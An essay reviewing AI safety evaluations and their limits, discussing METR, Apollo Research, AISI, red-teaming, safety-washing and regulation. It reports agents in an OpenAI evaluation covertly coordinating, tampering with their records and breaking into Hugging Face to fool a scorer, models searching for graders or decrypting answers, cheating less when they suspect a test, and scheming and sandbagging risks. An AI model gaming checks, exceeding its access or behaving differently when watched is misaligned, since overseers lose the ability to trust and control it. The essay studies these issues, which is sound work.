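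An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise, which suggests that somebody at the company wanted to use the results. METR's progress report describes the weaknesses but doesn't mention any repairs. The clearest change in the companies' behaviour was that they took part. Four competitors showed confidential information to the same outside group and accepted a public report they had no right to veto, although they could redact their own information or quietly withdraw.

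METR expected agents to become capable of more robust rogue deployments in the following months. About seven weeks after the report came out, OpenAI, which had taken part in METR's pilot, lost control of a large group of agents during one of its own cyber evaluations. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report's general warning about internal agents wasn't enough to prevent the attack, but the report hadn't identified the weakness these agents used, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored a specific warning.

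OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which The Decoder described as an attempt to steal solutions to a benchmark. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed and much stranger account of what happened.

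In the benchmark, ExploitGym, agents had to break into software using a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could exchange messages through a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 of them did so, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

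Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they thought the scoring system would read the record of their actions and reject flags they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so hundreds of them began working together to fool it. Some tried to tamper with their own records, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check of the agents' records, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

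Without the investigation, the public would have known about the break-in but might still have seen it as a simple theft of answers. Locking up the answers wouldn't have done much to prevent another attack, because these agents already had a way to produce them. It would have been more useful to remove the impossible tasks, separate the agents properly and watch for coordination between them.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Their account is still limited, because they relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, which left out a later attack on its own infrastructure.

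Wijk and colleagues say that their findings partly informed OpenAI's report on the incident. It's harder to credit them with the repairs that followed, because their work didn't cover OpenAI's plans for fixing its systems. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing models. The company used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

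The company's in-house red-teaming therefore directly influenced the repairs, but containment became so urgent only after a real attack. This complicates the case for evaluation, which is supposed to reveal dangers before they cause harm. It also suggests that evaluators can be especially useful right after an incident, when a company has to act and needs to know what went wrong.

### Law and policy

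Evaluators have probably had their most lasting influence on the law by proposing a way to regulate AI. METR helped propose frontier safety policies before California and New York wrote them into law. No single test result brought this about, and METR deserves only part of the credit because companies, academics and legislators also shaped the rules.

Individual results have had more influence on governments since April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. AISI soon provided independent evidence by testing Mythos Preview that same month. The Center for American Progress traces President Donald Trump's June executive order on AI to Anthropic's announcement. The order was a marked change for Trump, who had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order. It led to a voluntary framework for the most capable models, which the administration reportedly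 finalised in August.

AISI's later tests also helped show that the problem wasn't limited to one company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-stage attack simulations. This was useful to governments because restricting Mythos alone would do little good if competitors were about to release something similar. A company can't easily provide this kind of evidence itself because it doesn't have access to its rivals' unreleased models.

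Apollo Research argued that regulators should require specific action after a worrying result, and the American response still falls well short of that. The executive order said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, yet the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic ten days later. The administration has since declined to publish its voluntary framework. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw therefore can't predict whether the government will do nothing, ask for a fix or take the model offline. That uncertainty could make evaluators' findings very influential, but also make companies reluctant to let outsiders look for flaws.

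Britain has a more direct route from test to response, since AISI and the NCSC are both part of the government. Zero Energy gave the NCSC something more specific to warn organisations about than a general rise in AI capability. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired or built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Attacks were also quickly getting cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed about two-fifths of the money and a little over a third of the time. But the NCSC's warning was advice, so it reduces the risk only if organisations improve their defences.

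The Hugging Face attack has given supporters of regulation another argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigations of the attack as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. OpenAI also asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. METR has called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the worst ones investigated in more depth, preferably by independent researchers. These are still proposals, and OpenAI, having just had a serious accident, has obvious reasons to support rules that would also apply to its competitors.

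California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI itself had disclosed the break-in, so the state could learn of it without help from evaluators. Published evaluations could still matter in such cases, because a company will find it harder to call an accident unforeseeable if an outside evaluator had recently warned it about the risk.

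## Do evaluations measure what matters?

Evaluations are good at showing that a model can do a well-defined task. They are much worse at showing that a model can't do something, that it will behave well when nobody is testing it, or what its successor will be like. Safety frameworks depend on all of these, so critics argue that companies and governments rely too heavily on tests.

### Why a failed attempt proves so little

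When a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have been unlucky or used the model badly.

Bad luck alone can hide a lot. Suppose that testers give a model 20 attempts at an attack, and it fails every time. Suppose also that its real chance of success is 5% on each attempt, independently of the others:

```
chance of failing all 20 test attempts:
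    0.95^20 ≈ 36%

chance that an attacker with 100 attempts
succeeds at least once:
    1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%
```

More than a third of the time, the testers would see only failures from a model that would almost certainly succeed for an attacker who kept trying. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in the Zero Energy test cost $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost less than $17,000.

If a model fails 300 times in a row, its chance of success is probably below 1%. But that estimate applies only to the method used in the test, and a better method can change the result completely. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

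Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, but their point about upper limits doesn't depend on that pessimism.

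Evaluators need to check even a model's successes. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested on web research and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way shows a worrying ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

The missing upper limit matters more for some risks than for others. To rule out misuse of an existing model, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from it. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because testers can use a version without safety training or train the model further in the dangerous skill. Testers would lose this advantage if somebody stole the model or the developer published it. They might also struggle to match a hostile government's specialists.

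A model acting on its own is harder to assess, since it may use abilities that no human managed to draw out. It might also deliberately do badly on the test. Developers can try to prevent this by training it on examples of the task, but nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Testers can also give the model a chance to do harm when it seems that nobody is watching. Harmful behaviour would be important evidence, but good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test.

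*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), sets out the conditions under which a model's failure on a test counts as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and must have drawn out its full ability. The test tasks must also be ones the model would have to master before it could cause the harm. For example, a model's failure to write malicious software is weak evidence of safety if it could instead break into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

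The paper proposes that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications aren't good enough. It recommends testing even when nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results can be useful without proving that a model is safe.

Companies rely on such negative judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model. That seems a reasonable way to use weak evidence that a danger is absent. Removing the safeguards on that evidence would have been much riskier.

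Evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's hacking ability, but this matters less than it did in 2024 because the best models plainly can hack. The case that they are safe therefore depends more on propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do, and Barnett and Thiergart think the evidence from these tests is the weakest.

### Four criteria and one famous test

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, worried that people were proposing safety evaluations mainly because something had to be done. Ngo judged them by four criteria, and often saw proposals that failed all of them. A good safety evaluation should:

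1. measure something that researchers can study rigorously, with few arbitrary choices that would let them get the result they wanted
2. give information across a wide range of ability, rather than only when a model crosses a single line
3. concentrate on abilities that clearly worry people, including people who don't already expect an AI catastrophe
4. prompt a useful response.

METR's "time horizon" is a good test case because many people use it to judge the pace of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

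*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside check of METR's measure, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's graph don't always mean equal progress.

METR also treats its estimate of how long people take on each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons grow that much in a little over four months, so such an error would shift a forecast of when models will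 reach a certain level by only a few months.

The time horizon easily meets Ngo's requirement for information across a wide range, because researchers can use it to compare a model that can do a few minutes' work with one that can do several days' work. Zero Energy, by contrast, no longer distinguishes between the best models.

It does less well on clearly worrying abilities, because most of the tasks are ordinary software work. Ngo doubted that tests of automated AI research would alarm anyone who wasn't already worried. That has become less true. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes the fears of runaway self-improvement that followed METR's report in early November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

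The time horizon's main weakness is that it isn't obvious what a developer should do differently at 27 hours than at 20. Zero Energy did much better here, since both OpenAI and the NCSC had a use for the result. But Ngo also thought an evaluation should aim either to produce insight or to persuade, because attempts to do both tend to achieve neither. The time horizon is a good source of insight, so it isn't a bad evaluation just because it doesn't lead to a particular action, but somebody else has to work out what to do about the trend.

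### Running out of things that are easy to measure

METR also warned in its November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, partly because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model outperforms all of them, comparing it with people reveals little about how much better it is.

Longer tasks could restore some of the difficulty, but they are expensive. One person needs more than three working days to finish a 27-hour task, and evaluators need several people to get a reliable average time. If the trend continues, evaluators will need to double the length of tasks every few months.

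The tasks that are easiest to score may also be unrepresentative. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best in fields like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Models therefore improve fastest at the kind of task that is easiest to score.

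METR responded by adding tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said the field needed much more work. These tests are closer to what matters for automating research, but they are less rigorous by Ngo's criterion because they depend on the opinions of a few human judges.

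The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Tests can therefore overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them, and better elicitation fixes only the understatement.

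### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness makes propensity tests especially hard to interpret. It first became a practical problem for Apollo Research in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's chief executive, describes a Claude model that remarked in 1–2% of cases that it might be in a test. During one large OpenAI training run, the rate rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a later one, which regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

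Those figures include only cases where a model mentioned the test in its written reasoning. Hobbhahn asked how much anyone could trust the remaining 80%, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic has since looked inside its models for signs of awareness. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the latest results:

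| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% could include both models that behaved better because they suspected a test and models that took a risk because they thought nothing was real.

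A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

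*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false explanation pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The models that did much worse in tests than in real use were often the ones that guessed the purpose wrongly.

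These results may be compatible. The line that stopped Fable 5.2 cheating mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can behave as the testers hope, but one that guesses wrongly may, for example, ignore a warning because it assumes the testers only care whether it finishes the job.

There is also some evidence that models act much the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* found this, and mentions another group with the same result. But its automatic detectors made errors that only became clear when people read the transcripts, so it is hard to know how much to trust the finding.

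Evaluators often don't know which way to correct a score for a model's awareness that it is being tested, because this awareness doesn't always make models look safer. If it did, evaluators could treat every good result as a best case. Hobbhahn worries that attempts to remove the awareness may just make it less visible.

It also makes the job slower. Apollo's staff now spend part of their time making test scenarios convincing to models, which can mean adapting a scenario to a model's mistakes. In one test involving a model's successor, the OpenAI model they were testing did not accept that its successor could be anything except GPT-5, so Apollo had to rewrite the whole scenario.

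### Testing too late

Even a perfect test can come too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only once it was finished, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing only at that stage misses some of the most serious risks.

A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment while only the developer's staff were using it, or tamper with the training of its successor. Hobbhahn told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack supports this, because it began in an internal evaluation and a test scheduled for just before release could not have prevented it.

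Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. Testing a single agent in a well-built environment, for example, would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents could coordinate. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers' control
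- strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency to do so
- the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally
- the company would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

Ordinary outside testing deals directly with only the second.

Training can also remove evidence that a model is dangerous. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and testers couldn't follow its reasoning. An earlier version might be worse at choosing when to misbehave, or its reasoning might be easier to follow, so testers who saw only the final version would miss their best chance to catch it.

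A developer might cause this by accident. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning during training and add examples of more acceptable reasoning. The model improves, so they do the same the next time. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the company has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm its staff, possibly without changing the model's intentions.

Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training. But its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's work with OpenAI has already shown models increasingly favouring the grader's preferences over users' instructions as training progressed.

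### Predicting the next model

Apollo Research, which had built its reputation on testing models for scheming, made evaluations its second priority in May 2026. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts a "Science of Scheming" first, because researchers can't predict from tests of today's models what the next generation will do. Apollo now wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. One project studies whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models on longer tasks.

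Safety frameworks are meant to get around this problem by testing for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to add protections. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the two kinds of ability may be shorter than the time between tests. There may be no gap if one breakthrough produces both. Apollo found that its tests for precursors of scheming poorly predicted how models did on its later scheming tests.

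The time horizon shows that some forecasting is possible. The trend has been fairly regular, and it persists when outsiders change the method. But it forecasts the length of tasks that models will be able to complete, and is little help in predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Nobody has found a comparable trend for whether models will deceive their developers.

Apollo's decision is significant because an organisation that sells evaluation expertise had little to gain from admitting how little evaluations can predict. But Apollo said in the same announcement that testing campaigns "remain central", since researchers need to observe many models to distinguish general patterns from one model's quirks. It was also recruiting people to design and run evaluations. Apollo now sees tests partly as data for a theory of how scheming arises, though nobody has yet shown that the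 theory can predict anything.

### What the replies can answer

Supporters of evaluation can accept most of these criticisms and still think the work is worthwhile, because catching even some dangers reduces the risk. Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests can show the latest point at which someone must act. This is a good answer to the complaint that tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

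Partial detection is less useful when models can recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Catching nine out of ten badly behaved models would help a great deal if the tenth escaped by chance, but the tenth would probably be the one best at recognising tests, and so perhaps the most capable and dangerous. Partial detection therefore does more to reduce misuse and clumsy misbehaviour than to reduce the risk from a competent schemer.

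Better access for outside evaluators would address the complaint that testing happens too late. Apollo's proposed training-run assessments would let outsiders test unfinished versions of a model, inspect the data and rewards used in training, and review what the developer did when something went wrong. The outsiders could work while training continued, so they needn't delay a release.

These assessments would also help with evaluation awareness, because inspectors could examine how a model behaved during training instead of in a staged scenario. Monitoring a model in real use has the same advantage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

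Developers guard their training methods closely. Apollo Research says that even with perfect access, it isn't clear how to test for scheming, because nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge. It suggests starting small, for example by having developers run outsiders' tests on unfinished models or share data from old training runs. In November it announced a pilot inside OpenAI.

Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Access also can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for, and it helps with forecasting only if researchers learn how their observations from one training run carry over to the next.

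A third reply is that weak methods are a reason for good people to join the field. Some funders who think existing evaluations aren't good enough take a similar view. Ngo favoured funding talented people to work on evaluations despite the criticisms. Ngo expected a few evaluations to be worth far more than the rest, as in other sciences, and thought people overlooked this because the field is unusually easy to enter. If that's right, a researcher who designs one excellent test could do a lot of good, while someone who adds another routine set of questions may do very little.

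This reply works only for problems that better researchers could solve, such as weak elicitation, unrealistic scenarios, and poor scoring of open-ended work. Barnett and Thiergart think that researchers, however skilled, can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities from its behaviour alone, so someone who wants to solve that problem should probably work on understanding what happens inside models. People still have plenty to do on the more tractable problems. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that an AI designed for them, although that may change because models are improving so quickly.

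## Can evaluation do harm by giving false reassurance or helping AI companies advance?

Evaluation can do harm if people treat a test that finds no problems as proof of safety, if a company advertises a good score that has little to do with safety, or if developers use the tests to make their models more capable or only make them look safer. The best evidence of this comes from public benchmarks and early red-teaming exercises. There is much less evidence that the work of METR, Apollo Research or AISI has made anyone less safe.

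### The case that evaluation is worse than nothing

In early 2026, Gabriel Alfour argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that evaluation harms efforts to prevent human extinction. Alfour wanted no more money or attention to go to evaluation, and thought it should perhaps stop altogether.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) compares evaluation with a project of Alfour's own. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces Alfour as a co-founder of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and an adviser to ControlAI, an AI policy non-profit. The essay mentions the ControlAI role and says Alfour originated the plan that ControlAI follows, which is to tell lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. It also recommends ControlAI to people who work on or fund evaluation.

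The argument starts from two of Apollo's assumptions, that regulators require independent audits and that they require action after a worrying result. Alfour wrote that no such regulation existed. If companies are free to release dangerous systems, identifying those systems doesn't achieve much. Alfour also believed that no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model, which is no longer true.

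Commenters replied that regulation did exist and listed the EU's AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. One thought evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. Another said lawmakers struggle to pass a rule until somebody has worked out the technical details of enforcing it. If testing organisations already exist, a new law only has to require companies to work with them.

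The commenters were right that AI regulation exists, but Alfour's complaint was narrower. Neither California nor New York makes a company hold back a model after a bad result. Illinois has required audits since Alfour wrote, but its auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. Alfour is therefore mostly right about the missing rules. But it doesn't follow that evaluation is "not worth much", because OpenAI repaired its biological safeguards after AISI's attacks even though no law required it to. The missing rules are a good reason to doubt that evaluators can stop releases, but a weak one to doubt that they can get flaws fixed or help lawmakers write better rules.

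Alfour also accused evaluators of diverting effort from regulation, but gave little evidence beyond the field's prominence. METR helped propose the safety frameworks that California and New York later wrote into law, which is evidence against the accusation. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence could still reply that the frameworks gave politicians a comfortable way to avoid one.

### Who should have to prove what?

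The other main argument in Alfour's essay is that if experts seriously disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the company running it should have to prove that it won't. In his view, evaluators instead let the company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Since they admit their tests can't certify a model as safe, a dangerous model can go ahead just because nobody found the danger in time.

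*Shifting the burden of proof*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says companies should have to develop tests that can prove their models safe. A reader of *Reframing the burden of proof*, another earlier post with the same message, agreed but preferred aviation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model, because the FDA had kept some fairly safe and highly effective medicines off the market.

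One commenter on Alfour's essay answered that evaluators hadn't shifted the burden. In common-law countries, a new product is generally legal until lawmakers decide otherwise, so people who want AI regulated already have to make the case for it. The commenter compared AI with medicines. American companies could once sell almost any drug, but rules accumulated over decades, and in 1962 the government made companies prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. According to the commenter, this took both public outcry over a disaster and earlier, weaker rules to build on.

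This history supports both Alfour and the evaluators. Expertise in testing was useful once politicians wanted to act, but they wanted to act only after a disaster. An evaluator who hopes to prepare for such a moment is relying on somebody else to create the political demand, or on an accident that doesn't kill too many people.

Even if Alfour is right that companies should bear the burden of showing their systems are safe, they would still need evaluations to produce the evidence, and somebody competent would have to check it. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* proposes roughly this.

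The wording of a safety framework also affects who bears the burden of proof. Testers bear it if safeguards apply only once a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, while the company bears it if safeguards apply unless tests rule the ability out. Anthropic did something closer to the second when it kept its biological safeguards despite a fairly reassuring assessment. A carelessly written threshold can shift the burden onto the public, though evaluation itself does not.

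Alfour's last criticism was that evaluators depend on the companies they test and only appear to be neutral. In Alfour's experience, people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. The evidence for this is thin, though Alfour did search the organisations' websites for "extinction" and found two results for METR, one for Apollo Research and none for AISI. METR has since published a report on whether AI agents could go rogue inside the companies that build them, which is unlikely to reassure many readers.

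### Red-teaming as security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red-teaming was becoming "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They studied public accounts of six red-teaming exercises on early models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, as well as 104 research papers.

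All six exercises found problematic or risky behaviour, but none led a company to withhold the model. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the easiest kind of harm to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the problems, and it was often difficult to tell whether the developer had done enough to address them. Feffer and colleagues feared that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company says it has red-teamed a model without saying what the testers found.

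The research papers had a similar problem of emphasis. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with things almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

But Feffer and colleagues were criticizing the use of red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. They wanted companies to keep doing it, because in all six cases they studied it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledged that companies might do better red-teaming in private. Their study shows how a red-teaming exercise could mislead people, but they didn't measure whether anyone had been misled.

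Some practices have improved since then. AISI spent months working on OpenAI's biological safeguards, compared with a crowdworker's half-hour. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledged a "healthy dose of skepticism" about the field and described attacking whole products in realistic ways instead of only testing the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found most efforts too narrowly focused on technical flaws in models.

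Companies can also leave a misleading impression by reporting only half of their results. Chris Cundy and co-authors argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards, whereas most publish only one set of results. Readers who see only the results with safeguards can't tell how much harm the model could do once somebody gets past them, and readers who see only the results without safeguards can't tell whether the safeguards work.

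Even an accurate report can make people complacent. A commenter on Alfour's essay worried that politicians who know little about AI might relax if told that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe, and later wish that somebody had pushed them harder to pay attention. The commenter admitted that this was a shaky basis for deciding what to tell people. An evaluator who held back reassuring results would also lose credibility when they had bad news to report. It is better to report the trend along with the result, as METR did in its report on rogue deployments.

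### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

In 2023, Apollo Research listed "safety washing" as a risk of auditing. The term means using the appearance of safety work to make a product or company look safer than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) showed how easily a company could do this with popular benchmarks.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the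 reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long reading tasks, used to study how people can supervise stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
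| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability about as closely as one exam tracks the other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its score on one of these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety.

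Ren and colleagues also found Google DeepMind misusing a benchmark in this way. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a version with ambiguous questions and a version in which the text makes the answer clear. The clear version checks comprehension, as BBQ's creators explained, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues took this as evidence that a benchmark's creators can't prevent safety-washing just by explaining how people should use it.

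A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and a benchmark with a high correlation may still measure something important. For example, models that know more may really spread fewer misconceptions. In that case the problem will probably shrink as models improve, and safety researchers should work on something else.

The study is also a poor argument against capability evaluations like Zero Energy. Those tests are meant to track capability, and no company could present a high score as progress on safety, because a high score is bad news. Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of weapons-related knowledge weren't prone to safety-washing. Their warning applies most to people who want to build public benchmarks for honesty, ethics or "alignment".

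Later studies have found that safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label tended to rank models in a similar order. Safety tests that shared a label such as "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often didn't, and the correlation between two such tests was frequently close to zero or negative. The paper doesn't attribute this to bad design, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But if two "refusal" tests give different results about which model is safer, a company can publish the result it prefers.

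Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether 571 records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its headline measure, called F1, combines the share of the model's warnings that were right (precision) with the share of unsafe records it caught (recall). Suppose a model simply answers "unsafe" every time:

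```
precision = 0.527    (just over half of the warnings are right)
recall    = 1        (it catches every unsafe record)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / 1.527
   ≈ 0.69
```

That beats five of the 21 real models tested, all of which tried to tell the records apart. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that agrees to help but bungles the job can look safer than a competent one. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests measure different behaviour, so the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid; but it does make choosing a model for its "safety score" unwise.

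Some early evidence also suggests that more capable agents can be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, notes that in several benchmarks the more capable models were more vulnerable to attack or misbehaved more on their own. A benchmark that rewards general ability could therefore give higher scores to less safe agents.

### Evaluations as a legal shield

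Companies might also use evaluations to persuade governments that stricter rules are unnecessary. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques partly to influence the law. *The Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2026) warns that talking about AI "standards" can obscure important policy decisions. For example, a standard might specify how to measure a model's help with a cyberattack, but somebody still has to decide how much help is too much. If a company sets that limit and calls it a standard, that policy decision can look technical.

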